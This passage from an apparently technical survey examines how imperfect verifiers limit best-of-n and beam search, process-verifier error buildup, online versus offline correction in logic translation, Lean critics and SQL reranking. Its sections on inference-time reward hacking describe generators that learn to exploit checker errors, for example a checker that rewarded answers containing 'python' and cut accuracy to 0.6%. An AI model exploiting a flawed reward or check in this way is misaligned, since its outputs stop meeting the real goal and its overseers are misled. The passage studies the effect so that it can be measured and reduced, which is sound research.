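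A second, independent check of the first 180 would leave 81 right candidates and 9 wrong ones. But a step scorer that rereads the same text gives the same score, and a different verifier may make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes.

Choosing the top-scoring candidate makes the problem worse. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analysed this with a simple model. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate out of n is correct, and its true quality is higher than the others' by Δ. The correct candidate gets only one draw of noise, but the best-scoring wrong candidate has the luckiest of n − 1 draws. On average, this raises its score by about:

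σ √(2 ln(n − 1))

This bonus exceeds the quality gap Δ once n is greater than 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²), which Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful number of candidates. This limit is very sensitive to the verifier's quality. It is between two and three candidates when Δ equals σ, eight when Δ is 2σ, and 91 when Δ is 3σ.

Dalal and colleagues describe their limit as conservative, and it is probably more conservative than it looks. They assume that exactly one candidate is correct, however large the pool gets. If a fixed share of candidates were correct, and the noise were the same for all of them, a higher score would always mean a higher chance of being correct, so taking the best of a larger pool would keep helping. A larger pool would hurt in a single round of selection only if the verifier's errors left wrong candidates over-represented among the very highest scores.

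Their experiments compared two scores in beam search. One was perplexity, which measures how unlikely the generator finds its own text and needs no trained verifier. The other came from the Math-Shepherd process reward model. At width k, the program extended each of k partial solutions in k ways and kept the best k of the results. Accuracy on 5,975 questions from ten subjects was:

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Trained verifier, width 1 | Trained verifier, width 4 |
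|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Despite the paper's title, wider search made results worse only with the untrained score. Those drops are uncertain, with standard errors at width 4 of 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. The trained verifier still improved results at the largest width tested. Wider beams were too slow to run, since a single subject took about a week on one graphics processor at width 4.

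The perplexity signal was weak. In the logs, the top two candidates scored less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 selections on biology questions. In one case, the search dropped a correct solution because a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins, and comparing width 2 with width 1 on a small set of problems, before running a wider search.

Trained verifiers can fail in the same way on unfamiliar material, where Fadeeva and colleagues saw wider beam searches lose accuracy. Their own method held up better, even when they added noise to the scores. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* gives a likely reason for the losses. With more computing, a search reaches more partial solutions unlike anything in the verifier's training data, and the verifier mistakenly gives some of them high scores. The paper proposes a second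 model that predicts when the verifier's scores are unreliable.

### Over-optimising the score

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the pattern of errors that makes more selection harmful in best-of-n, which samples n finished outputs and returns the one with the highest score. The paper compares best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

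An invented example shows how few overrated outputs it takes. Rank all the outputs that a generator might write by verifier score. Suppose that 20% of the bottom half are correct, and 60% of those between the middle and the 98th percentile. In the top 2%, where the verifier's worst mistakes collect, only 10% are correct. The chance that best-of-n returns a correct output is:

| Samples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 32 | 100 |
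|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 39% | 48% | 54% | 46% | 36% | 17% |

The first few samples help because they make the verifier unlikely to choose an output from the bottom half. After that, each extra sample mainly raises the chance that the pool includes an overrated output, which the verifier then chooses. The result is worse with 32 samples than with one.

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that true quality, plotted against the number of samples, has at most one turning point. The theorem is too broad as stated, because it lets true quality depend on the score in any way. Suppose an output at score percentile u (from 0 to 1) has true quality u − u⁵ + 0.3u⁵⁰. Average quality is then 0.34 with one sample, 0.39 with three, 0.22 with 50 and 0.29 with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The curve does have a single peak if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls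 after it.

The difference matters for HedgeTune, a remedy that looks for the turning point and stops there. It needs a set of outputs with verifier scores and true quality ratings, perhaps from a stronger model that would be too expensive to use all the time. HedgeTune can choose the number of samples for best-of-n, or the strength λ of a softer rule that picks each output with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0, the softer rule ignores the verifier, and at very high λ it becomes best-of-n. A third option, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of samples at random around a chosen average. It comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high score and staying near the generator's usual output.

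One test used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the scores so that, only at the top, a higher score meant lower quality. With just the top 5% affected, the softer rule gave about 10% higher true quality than best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onwards. Other tests used very small reward models, with 44 million parameters, trained to imitate a larger one's preferences. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Some of these models produced the same rise and fall without any alteration to their scores. All the tests used finished responses and scores for general quality, so they provide little evidence about how many candidates *per step* a step verifier can support.

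Training a generator on a verifier's scores applies the same pressure for much longer. *Checking the Checkers* collects results from such training, and they suggest that the type of error matters more than the rate. When researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions, a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH problems, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In an arithmetic experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python" cut accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. A generator can learn to trigger an error like that, but not a random one. Process reward models have exploitable errors too. When one supplied the reward, a generator's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

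Search during decoding doesn't change the generator, so it can only find verifier errors that the generator's outputs already sometimes trigger. But a larger search will find them more often.

### Small errors in a long output

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how errors in a verifier's scores build up as the output gets longer. The verifier estimates the value of a partial output, which is the average quality of the generator's possible completions. If outputs are either valid or invalid, this value is the chance of ending with a valid one, which is what a verifier trained on rollouts learns to predict. The aim is to produce valid outputs in the same proportions as the generator would if it kept sampling and discarded every invalid output.

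If the verifier's scores are exact, this is easy to do one step at a time. The program picks each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the verifier's score. But even small errors in the scores can make the results badly wrong.

In their example, a generator writes H letters, choosing a, b or c at random each time, and an output is valid if it contains no c. The verifier always gives c a score of zero, so every finished output is valid. Its only fault is that it overrates any partial output ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. The program should write a and b equally often, but it writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε). With ε = 0.1, that is 52.4% instead of 50%. The effect of this small bias depends on the length:

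| Length | Expected number of a's | Correct expected number | Distortion of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 5,000 | 0.98 |

The last column gives the total variation distance, calculated with a normal approximation. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the actual and intended distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, but the random variation in their number grows only with √H, so the distance is proportional to ε√H until it approaches 1. A tenfold lower ε would allow outputs a hundred times longer for the same distance.

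As with the three-digit strings above, the bias matters only if the user wants varied outputs or takes a vote over many of them.

The other example is a verifier that reacts to each digit one step late. The generator writes random binary digits, but in the target distribution each digit is a one 73% of the time. The verifier gives every partial output the correct score for that output without its last digit. These scores are never wrong by more than a factor of two. But when the program chooses the next digit, zero and one get the same score, so it writes ones only half the time.

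Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors don't grow with output length if the scores are consistent, meaning that each partial output's score equals the average score of its possible continuations. Training a verifier to predict each score separately doesn't enforce this condition.

Beam search can fail even when the verifier's scores are completely accurate. Suppose every output that starts with 1 is nearly worthless, while outputs that start with 0 are usually worthless but occasionally perfect. If the average value is slightly higher after 1, beam search keeps only partial outputs that start with 1 and never finds a perfect one. In Rohatgi and colleagues' version with 40 binary digits, the beam would have to hold more than 500,000 partial outputs to avoid this. Sampling in proportion to value finds a perfect output at least a third of the time.

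### VGB and random backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, uses late information by sometimes deleting the last step. In the method from Botta and colleagues, the program deletes a fixed amount of text when the verifier rejects it. VGB instead makes deletion one of the options at every move:

1. Give the option of deleting the last step a weight equal to the verifier's score for the current text.
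2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the verifier's score for the text with the step added.
3. With probability one half, do nothing. Otherwise, choose one of the options with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Stop after a set number of moves. If the output is unfinished at that point, start again.

The pause in the third step is there for the mathematical proof. The late verifier shows how the rest of the algorithm works. Without the pauses, VGB deletes the last digit 65% of the time if it is a 0 but only 41% of the time if it is a 1. VGB thus uses the late score to remove zeros, whereas a plain sampler can't use that score at all.

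If the verifier overrates a partial output, VGB reaches it more often, but the high score also makes VGB more likely to leave it by deleting the last step. These effects cancel exactly, so in the long run, how often VGB visits a finished output depends only on the generator's probability for it and the verifier's score for it.

VGB's main guarantee requires an exact check of finished outputs and a score for every partial output that is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. Under these conditions, VGB can bring the distribution of finished outputs as close as desired to the target, even if ε is large. The required number of moves grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴, so a verifier that is off by a factor of two multiplies the bound by 16 compared with an exact one.

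The H² appears because, even with a perfect verifier, VGB is as likely to delete a step as to add one. It therefore moves back and forth at random, and a random walk needs around H² moves to cover a distance of H. A run may also end on an unfinished output, so getting a finished one can take about H runs and H³ moves in total. For 50 steps, that is roughly 125,000 moves, compared with 50 for plain generation. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a modification that reduces the total to about H².

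A trained verifier may be badly wrong about a few partial outputs, and an exact final check may not exist. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result that requires the scores to be accurate only on average, in ratio terms, over the partial outputs of the target distribution. The bound on the number of moves rises to about H⁵, and the guarantee is much looser because it only limits how much rarer most good outputs can become. With 100 steps and scores off by a factor of two, it would allow 90% of the target's outputs to be up to 192,000 times too rare. That limit is still far better than a gap that grows exponentially with length.

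Some standards of accuracy seem reasonable but are too weak for any efficient algorithm to succeed. Suppose only one string of 40 binary digits is valid, and a verifier scores every partial string zero until past the halfway point. Its scores are never wrong by more than one in a million, because the true chance of success is tiny until then. But the program has no guidance over the first 20 digits, so it would need about a million guesses to find them. Low average error on the generator's own outputs isn't enough either, since those outputs may hardly ever resemble good ones. Training on rollouts usually minimizes this average error, so a verifier can do well by that measure and still be useless on problems the generator almost always fails.

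For their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues simplified VGB to stop at the first finished output, which makes it faster but can bias the results. They used short outputs and small generators and did not test mathematical reasoning. With trained verifiers on the three-letter task, VGB came closer to the target distribution than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew as outputs got longer. On a task designed to make some values much harder to learn than others, it also found valid outputs in less time.

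On bracket sequences like those that Botta and colleagues used, simpler methods that choose among up to 32 candidate blocks at a time did not beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity at any setting tested. In another experiment, Qwen2.5 0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, with an exact check at the end. The error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for step-by-step sampling, but the two methods produced about the same share of distinct test cases (37.4% and 37.0%).

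VGB also helped without a trained verifier when the task was to write a 32-token English sentence that avoided the letter "e". A simple rule can reject any token that contains the letter, but it can't detect when the words so far will leave no natural way to continue. Rohatgi and colleagues added a fixed guess at how likely the generator was to break the rule at each remaining position. This guess controlled how often VGB deleted a token. Over a wide range of guesses, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those produced with the rule alone.

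## Evidence from translation into first-order logic

In a 2024 study of translation into first-order logic, Thatikonda and colleagues ran the same correctors online and offline, which directly tests whether a verifier's mistakes spread. The generator was LLaMA-2 13B, a 2023 model that wrote poor logic by current standards. Its scores are outdated, but the comparison between the two modes is still useful.

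Each test item consists of a short passage and a conclusion. The generator translates every sentence into a formula, and the theorem prover Prover9 works out whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. An item counts as correct if this answer matches the dataset's. Three datasets appear in the study:

- **ProofWriter** uses simple, formulaic English, such as "All red people are young". Its passages are long, with about 18 premises each, and the test set has 600 items.
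- **FOLIO** contains stories that people wrote on subjects from Yale's colleges to flea beetles, with formulas by human experts. A story has about five premises, and the test set has 203 items.
- **ProntoQA** resembles ProofWriter but uses invented words such as "jumpus". It has 500 test items and no training data.

### Syntactic and semantic errors

A syntactic error breaks the grammar of the formal language. The generator may leave out a quantifier, forget a bracket or use a symbol that Prover9 can't read, such as "≥". Prover9 then returns an error message. A semantic error produces a grammatical formula with the wrong meaning, like the one with ∃ in the rabbit example, so Prover9 accepts it. In another case, the generator wrote ¬High(NewHaven) for one sentence and Low(towerA) for another, where ¬ means "not". Prover9 can't connect the two because no formula relates Low to High.

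Using one predicate with different numbers of arguments is a borderline case. It often comes from misreading the passage, but Prover9 does detect it.

More capable models make fewer syntactic errors, so a larger share of their errors is semantic. Given a few examples to imitate, LLaMA-2 13B failed 95 FOLIO items because of syntactic errors and 59 because of semantic ones. For the larger LLaMA-2 70B, the counts were 19 and 113. A prover's error messages therefore become less useful as generators improve.

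### Two verifiers

The generator's input for each formula includes the passage, the predicate list and all earlier formulas. The two verifiers are T5-Large models, as in *PiVe*. One compares the predicate list with the passage. The other compares each formula with the sentence it translates, but it isn't given the passage's other formulas, so it can't check whether a repair is consistent with them.

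Thatikonda and colleagues trained a separate pair of verifiers for FOLIO and for ProofWriter, with different corruptions:

| | FOLIO | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate list | Leave out a predicate, an argument or both | Leave out a predicate; add or remove an argument; add a plural copy of a predicate; add a copy with an extra argument |
| Formula | Move a quantifier; leave out a quantifier; leave out the last bracket | Add or remove a negation; remove an argument from a fact; add or remove a quantifier; swap "and" with "if … then"; add a plural copy of a predicate |

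The FOLIO formula corruptions target syntax, and Prover9 could catch many of them by itself. Neither list of corruptions includes replacing ∀ with ∃, even though the paper uses that mistake in the rabbit sentence as its example of a semantic error.

A repair is easiest to follow on a very short passage in ProofWriter's style: "Anne is quiet. All red people are young." The conclusion is "Anne is young". The passage doesn't settle whether Anne is red, so the right answer is "unknown". With both verifiers online, the system might proceed like this:

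1. The generator lists Quiet(x), Red(x) and Young(x). The predicate verifier outputs "correct".
2. The generator writes Quiet(Anne). The formula verifier outputs "correct".
3. For the second sentence, the generator writes ∀x (Red(x) ∧ Young(x)), where ∧ means "and". According to this formula, everyone is red and everyone is young.
4. The formula verifier compares this with the sentence and outputs ∀x (Red(x) → Young(x)).
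5. The generator translates the conclusion as Young(Anne). Prover9 can derive neither this nor its opposite, so it answers "unknown".

Without the repair, Prover9 would have derived that Anne is young and returned "true". An offline verifier could have made the same repair after step 5, but in a longer passage the generator might by then have copied the mistake into another rule. If an online verifier wrongly changed → to ∧, the generator could copy that mistake too.

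### What the verifiers changed

The results for LLaMA-2 13B, after fine-tuning on 1,000 passages from the relevant dataset, were:

| | FOLIO | ProofWriter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning and decoding | 22.66% | 24.50% |
| One formula at a time, no verifier | 32.02% | 27.16% |
| Predicates corrected online, formulas offline | 37.44% | 29.05% |
| Predicates and formulas corrected online | 29.56% | 32.50% |

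On FOLIO, offline formula correction gave the best result, and online correction did worse than using no verifier. On ProofWriter, online correction did best. The verifiers added 7 to 49 seconds to a process that already took nearly three minutes per item.

Thatikonda and colleagues attribute the drop on FOLIO to a "domino effect", in which an error by the verifier passes into the next formula and can cause further errors. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because online correction helped on ProofWriter, where passages have over three times as many premises and a bad repair therefore has many more formulas to affect. Online correction also passes on good repairs. If the domino account is right, the formula verifier probably repaired more than it broke on ProofWriter and did the reverse on FOLIO, which is the break-even condition from the previous section.

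Readers can't check this directly because the paper doesn't report precision or recall for any of the four verifiers. It also includes no run with only the predicate verifier, so it's unclear how much of the gain from 32.02% to 37.44% came from predicates and how much from formulas.

The composition of the training data gives some reason to expect false alarms. Correct steps made up only 33–38% of the examples for each verifier, which teaches a model to expect mostly errors. The generator was probably right far more often than that on single formulas. If a FOLIO item needs about six correct formulas and 32% of items come out right, then roughly 83% of formulas were correct, assuming independent errors. (This is a rough figure, since a wrong formula can still lead to a right answer.)

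### Eleven items

The percentages on FOLIO correspond to 65, 76 and 60 correct items out of 203. The 17% improvement that Thatikonda and colleagues attribute to the verifiers is relative to the earlier score. The absolute gain was 5.4 percentage points, or 11 items.

If we treat the scores as independent samples, the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 4.7 points. So the gain is only slightly larger than one standard error, and the 7.9-point gap between offline and online correction is about 1.7 standard errors. The ProofWriter results are somewhat more reliable because the test set is larger. Online correction gained 5.3 points there, with a standard error of about 2.6.

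A paired comparison could be more sensitive, since every version of the system answered the same questions. It would require counts of how many items the verifiers fixed and how many they broke, but the paper reports only the totals. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a net gain of 11 if the verifiers fixed 11 items and broke none, but could easily produce the same gain if they fixed 40 and broke 29.

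FOLIO contains enough errors to make this gain uncertain. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked the split that supplied the test items and corrected 17 of its 202 answer labels (8.4%). They also found mistakes in 117 of 275 reference translations, counting all of a story's premises as one translation. In one story, the official formulas misspelled "Student" as "Studen" and "bonnie" as "bonne", and a prover treats the two spellings of each word as unrelated symbols.

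By Brunello and colleagues' count, at least 18% of individual sentences in the audited split of FOLIO have a wrong formula. The dataset was divided at random, so the training data probably has similar faults. Thatikonda and colleagues used the reference formulas as "correct" examples for their verifiers and as the targets for repairs. A verifier trained on such data learns to accept some mistakes and may learn to introduce others.

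ProofWriter's formulas were much cleaner. GPT-4o translated 15,000 passages, and Thatikonda and colleagues kept only the 10,424 for which Prover9 reached the known answer, a set they called ProofFOL. A later manual check of 1,018 statements from ProofFOL found 22 errors, about 2%. Cleaner training data may explain why online correction worked on ProofWriter but failed on FOLIO.

Final answers are also a weak measure of translation quality, as Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of the field. Wrong formulas can produce the right answer, and a single wrong formula can make the answer wrong even when the rest of the translation is perfect. Errors are especially likely to go undetected when the correct answer is "unknown", because a broken rule often leaves the prover unable to derive anything.

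### Did real errors make the difference?

Thatikonda and colleagues write that they added real errors to the verifiers' training data. They ran the fine-tuned generator on the passages it was trained on, compared its output with the reference formulas and treated every mismatch as an error. They say they did this particularly for FOLIO because of its complexity, but their table of training data lists real errors only for ProofWriter, with 326 predicate lists and 1,595 formulas.

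If the table is right, the formula verifier whose training included real errors helped when used during generation, while the one trained only on artificial errors did harm. That would suggest that training on real errors makes a verifier safer to use this way, consistent with the results on bug detection and self-correction described earlier.

But the table's labels for the verifiers' data may be swapped. Another table in the paper lists the larger augmented training set under FOLIO and the smaller one under ProofWriter, which is the opposite of what is in the text. If the labels for the verifiers' data are swapped too, the verifier trained on real errors was the one that failed online.

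Even with reliable labels, comparing two datasets couldn't settle the question. FOLIO and ProofWriter differ in the complexity of their language, the length of their passages, the quality of their formulas and the choice of artificial errors, and any of these differences could explain the result. A proper test would be to train two verifiers for the same dataset, one with real errors and one without, and run both online.

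### Larger effects without a verifier

Several simpler changes affected the scores as much as the verifiers did, or far more. Before training any verifiers, Thatikonda and colleagues used Prover9 to check the syntax of each FOLIO formula and had the generator sample again after an error. Accuracy was 35.46%, four fewer correct items than with the trained verifiers, but they dropped this method because repeated sampling took too long. They also trained LLaMA-2 on the same corrupted data to find and correct its own errors, which gave an accuracy of only 27.09%.

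On ProofWriter, writing one formula at a time appears to have caused most of the problem that the verifiers partly repaired. When the same fine-tuned model listed the predicates first and then wrote all the formulas in one pass, it scored 64.00% without a verifier. Writing one formula at a time, with both predicates and formulas corrected online, scored about half that. Thatikonda and colleagues attribute some of the 64.00% to extra formulas that the model invented and that happened to help. Writing one formula at a time prevents these additions. They don't say how many items this affected. The one-formula mode also tightly limits the length of each formula, which may have cut some of them short. On FOLIO, the one-pass method scored 31.52%, almost the same as one formula at a time.

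More training data had the largest effect. Fine-tuning on 5,000 ProofFOL passages instead of 1,000 raised LLaMA-2's ProofWriter score to 53.50%, and 10,000 raised it to 86.33%. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, reached 98.17% with 5,000 and made no syntax errors. The extra passages helped only on similar material. On FOLIO, they left LLaMA-2 at 34.48% and lowered Mistral's score from 35.96% with a few examples to 27.59%. Verifiers might therefore be worth trying where training data is scarce, which is how Thatikonda and colleagues saw FOLIO.

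Even there, the translation system got at most 37.44% of the FOLIO questions right with verifiers. LLaMA-2 13B did better, at 43.84%, when it saw a few examples and answered the questions directly, without translating them into logic.

### Checking only the predicates

A follow-up by Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, uses a much narrower check. The generators are four newer models with 3–4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on ProofFOL and FOLIO. They write the predicate list, then stop while a checker looks for predicates with inconsistent arity. They then write all the formulas together, and no checker inspects them.

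The checker is also untrained. It is Gemma-3-4B prompted with three worked examples, so it counts as a verifier only in a loose sense. In one example, about course requirements, the generator has listed the predicate CanTake twice, once with one argument and once with two. The repaired list keeps only the two-argument version, since a student takes a class. It also gives Take a second argument and drops the predicate Taken. A short program could have detected the two conflicting versions of CanTake, but it couldn't have determined which one suits the passage.

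Thatikonda and colleagues report that the checker improved results beyond what the two-stage method achieved alone. How much it could add depended heavily on the dataset. The table shows the range across the four generators before the checker was in place:

| | Accuracy | Items that failed because of arity |
|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (600 items) | 93–98% | 0–1 |
| FOLIO (203 items) | 31–41% | 8–17 |
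| ProntoQA (500 items) | 19–64% | 50–116 |

On ProofWriter there was almost nothing left to correct. On FOLIO, removing every arity error would add 4 to 8 points, and only if all the affected items then became correct. ProntoQA had the most room for improvement, at 10 to 23 points, but arity errors remained a problem there even with the checker. Thatikonda and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's invented vocabulary. Ordinary English usage suggests that "visits" needs two arguments, but it offers no such clue for "jumpus". ProntoQA also has no training set, so the checker had to rely on examples from ProofWriter, and Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that better-matched examples might help.

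This design avoids rewriting formulas one after another, the riskiest part of the 2024 system. It can still do harm because every formula uses the predicate list.

### Detecting errors and repairing them

More recent models are fairly good at judging formulas but less good at repairing them. For their audit, Brunello and colleagues prompted three models to judge each formula in FOLIO, the MALLS dataset, and a set of student exercises with known correct answers. A model could also call a sentence ambiguous, and it wrote a new formula whenever it didn't accept the old one. Gemma 4 31B, the best of the three, marked only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas as wrong. When a model judged a formula wrong, its replacement was right only about half the time, averaged over the models and datasets. On the student exercises, where the formulas were already correct, the models' changes lowered accuracy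 by up to 5%.

Brunello and colleagues therefore use the models to decide what a person should check. A reviewer guided by Gemma's verdicts could bring FOLIO to 90% accuracy by checking about 20% of the entries, whereas checking the same share in random order would bring it to 76%. These figures show that low false alarm rates are possible on this material, but not what a trained verifier could do, because the models had no special training for the task.

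Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, also found that poor diagnosis limits repair. Their system translates a legal rule into logic, translates the result back into English, and then translates that into logic again. If a solver finds that the two formulas differ, a language model diagnoses which of the three translations went wrong, and the system repairs that one. With Claude Opus 4.6 in every role, this worked better than starting over. With GPT-5.2 in every role, the diagnoses were unreliable and the advantage disappeared. It returned when Claude replaced GPT-5.2 for diagnosis alone.

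*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes another way to limit the risk, in a system for temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always or eventually. The system's learned repair model acts only after a formula has failed parsing or verification and simple edits, such as adding a bracket, haven't fixed it. The model therefore can't overwrite a formula that has already passed, but it also can't repair a semantic error that the checks accept.

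### Critics of formalised mathematics

Researchers who translate mathematics into Lean have the same problem with semantic errors. Lean can check that a theorem statement is well formed, but not that it matches the textbook. *Beyond Compilation* by Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) includes the statement that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The Lean version compiled but was false, because Lean's mathematics library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity. One of the two language models that judged this translation gave it 10 out of 10.

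In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers, which they call critics, for this task. The main training set has 4,000 pairs of problems and Lean statements, half of them wrong, with feedback from human experts. For some versions, they added real statements that had failed to compile and artificial errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro made by following a checklist. They trained their best critic by reinforcement learning on the 4,000 pairs, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the label.

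They tested the critics on 250 correct and 250 incorrect statements:

| | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 4.0% | 24.8% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 11.6% | 14.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained | 8.4% | 45.6% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, trained by the same method | 39.6% | 16.4% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, untrained | 4.4% | 17.2% | 89.2% |

Training increased both Qwen models' strictness more than their accuracy. For Qwen3-32B, misses fell by 10.4 points and false alarms rose by 7.6. The trained version therefore makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 42% of the statements are wrong. If the generator were wrong 10% of the time, the untrained version would give the right verdict in 94% of cases and the trained one in 88%.

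The generator Peng and colleagues used made enough errors for a strict critic to be useful. On 50 competition problems, 38% of its statements were correct on a single attempt, 54% when it retried until the statement compiled, and 84% when it retried until the statement compiled and the critic accepted it. Because the critic never rewrites anything, a false alarm only leads to another attempt.

In a larger sample of 500 problems, only 12.6% of first attempts passed both checks, and 47.2% of problems still had no accepted statement after 200 attempts. The 84% is therefore probably a share of accepted statements, not of all problems. The 12.6% also seems too low given the other figures. If 38% of first attempts were correct, a critic with an 11.6% false alarm rate should have accepted about a third of all first attempts. Either the 500 problems were harder, or the critic rejected many more correct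 statements than it did on the benchmark.

*Beyond Compilation* shows how such a check performs as the generator improves, although its judges are prompted models rather than trained critics. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 access to Lean's error messages while it translated 227 university-level statements. On average, this raised the share that compiled by 49.3 percentage points, but 22.1 points of that gain came from statements that the judges rejected for their meaning. Three human reviewers examined all 67 compiling statements that the judges had rejected from the version with every tool and confirmed 54 as real errors, so the judges' rejections were usually right with this generator.

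They then had GPT-5.2 judge translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 translations that compiled. A review by two other model-based checkers, one of them Claude Opus 5.5 itself, classified only 4 of these as translation errors. It attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to faulty source statements and 7 to one or the other. The review missed about one in six real errors when Zhang and colleagues compared it with human labels. But GPT-5.2 certainly made some mistakes, because it gave different grades to the two translations in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent. A corrector that acted on those 54 rejections would have spent nearly all its effort rewriting statements that the newer models had not mistranslated.

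## Evidence from text-to-SQL

Text-to-SQL resembles translation into logic, but here the verifier can have more to go on, because a program can run the query and show what the database returns. This helps less than it might seem to, since a query can run perfectly and answer a different question. Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023), in *LEVER*, illustrate this with the question "How many students in the class are between 20 and 30 years old?" A generator might write:

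SELECT name FROM students WHERE age > 20 AND age < 30

The database returns a list of names without any error message. The question asked for a number, so the repair is to count the rows:

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM students WHERE age < 30 AND age > 20

This returns 5. A list of names is obviously wrong when the question asks for a count, but other mistakes are much harder to spot from the result. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for all students and their grades, including students who have taken no courses. An INNER JOIN drops the students without courses and a LEFT JOIN keeps them, but both queries return a plausible table of names and grades.

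Most errors are of this silent kind. Liu and colleagues examined the mistakes of CodeS, a model fine-tuned for SQL, and found that 168 of 170 on the Spider benchmark and 658 of 667 on the BIRD benchmark were semantic. Spider and BIRD are the two most common tests in this field, and BIRD is the harder one. Both are usually scored by execution accuracy, which counts a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query written by an annotator.

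### Reading the result as well as the query

Ni and colleagues' verifier is a small language model that reads the question, the query and the result of running it. To train it, they sampled queries from the generator and labelled each one by comparing its result with the reference result, so the errors were real ones. The verifier outputs the probability that a query is correct. The program multiplies this by the generator's own probability for the query, then adds up the products for all queries that return the same result:

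score of a result = Σ P(query | question) × P(correct | question, query, result)

Their illustration uses the student question:

| Query | Result | Generator's probability | Verifier's probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT name … | John, … | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| SELECT COUNT(name) … | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| SELECT COUNT(*) … | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Uses a column that doesn't exist | Error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

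The generator's favourite is the list of names. The result 5 wins with a combined score of 0.35.

With Codex, an OpenAI programming model from 2022, the method raised accuracy on Spider from 77.3% to 81.9%. The baseline already discarded queries that failed to run and chose the most probable of the rest, so error messages alone don't explain the gain. Ni and colleagues also tested questions about single tables, school word problems and basic Python tasks. They report gains over this baseline of 4.6 to 10.9 points, although their published scores for the word problems give a gain of 11.9. The verifiers had about 0.5% as many parameters as Codex.

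Much of the verifier's gain on Spider depended on the execution results. Without them, accuracy fell by 3.0 points, to only 1.6 points above the baseline. Adding up the scores of queries with matching results did little to improve SQL accuracy and slightly lowered it with two weaker generators. Ni and colleagues suspect that many wrong queries return the same trivial result, such as 0 or an empty table, so their combined score exceeds that of the right one.

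The verifiers were good at rejecting obvious mistakes, but on three of the four datasets they were poor at ranking the best candidates. The generator's probability was more reliable for ranking those candidates, which is why combining the two worked best. The method failed most often because none of the samples was correct. The next most common reason was that a wrong program's result had the same type and range as the right program's, as in the INNER JOIN example.

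LEVER only reranks finished programs, so it can't introduce errors by editing a query, but it also can't answer a question correctly if every sampled program is wrong.

### How accurate does a verifier have to be?

Chen and colleagues, who treat each SQL clause as a step, asked in their 2024 study of tree search when a more active method is worth using. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote queries for 400 Spider questions and 300 BIRD questions, with equal numbers at each level of difficulty. They compared three methods:

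- **Reranking** sampled five finished queries and returned the one with the highest score.
- **Iterative correction** asked the generator to fix the best query so far, for up to ten rounds. It stopped early if the score passed 0.99 or failed to improve three times in a row.
- **Tree search** added one clause at a time. The generator completed each partial query in several ways, and the clause received the best score among those completions.

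The verifier scored complete queries even during tree search. Scoring partial queries would have been faster, but the language models struggled to do this in preliminary tests.

Chen and colleagues first simulated the verifier so they could control its accuracy. A program compared the first five rows of a query's result with the reference result and scored their overlap as a number s between 0 and 1. The simulated verifier returned s with probability τ and 1 − s otherwise.

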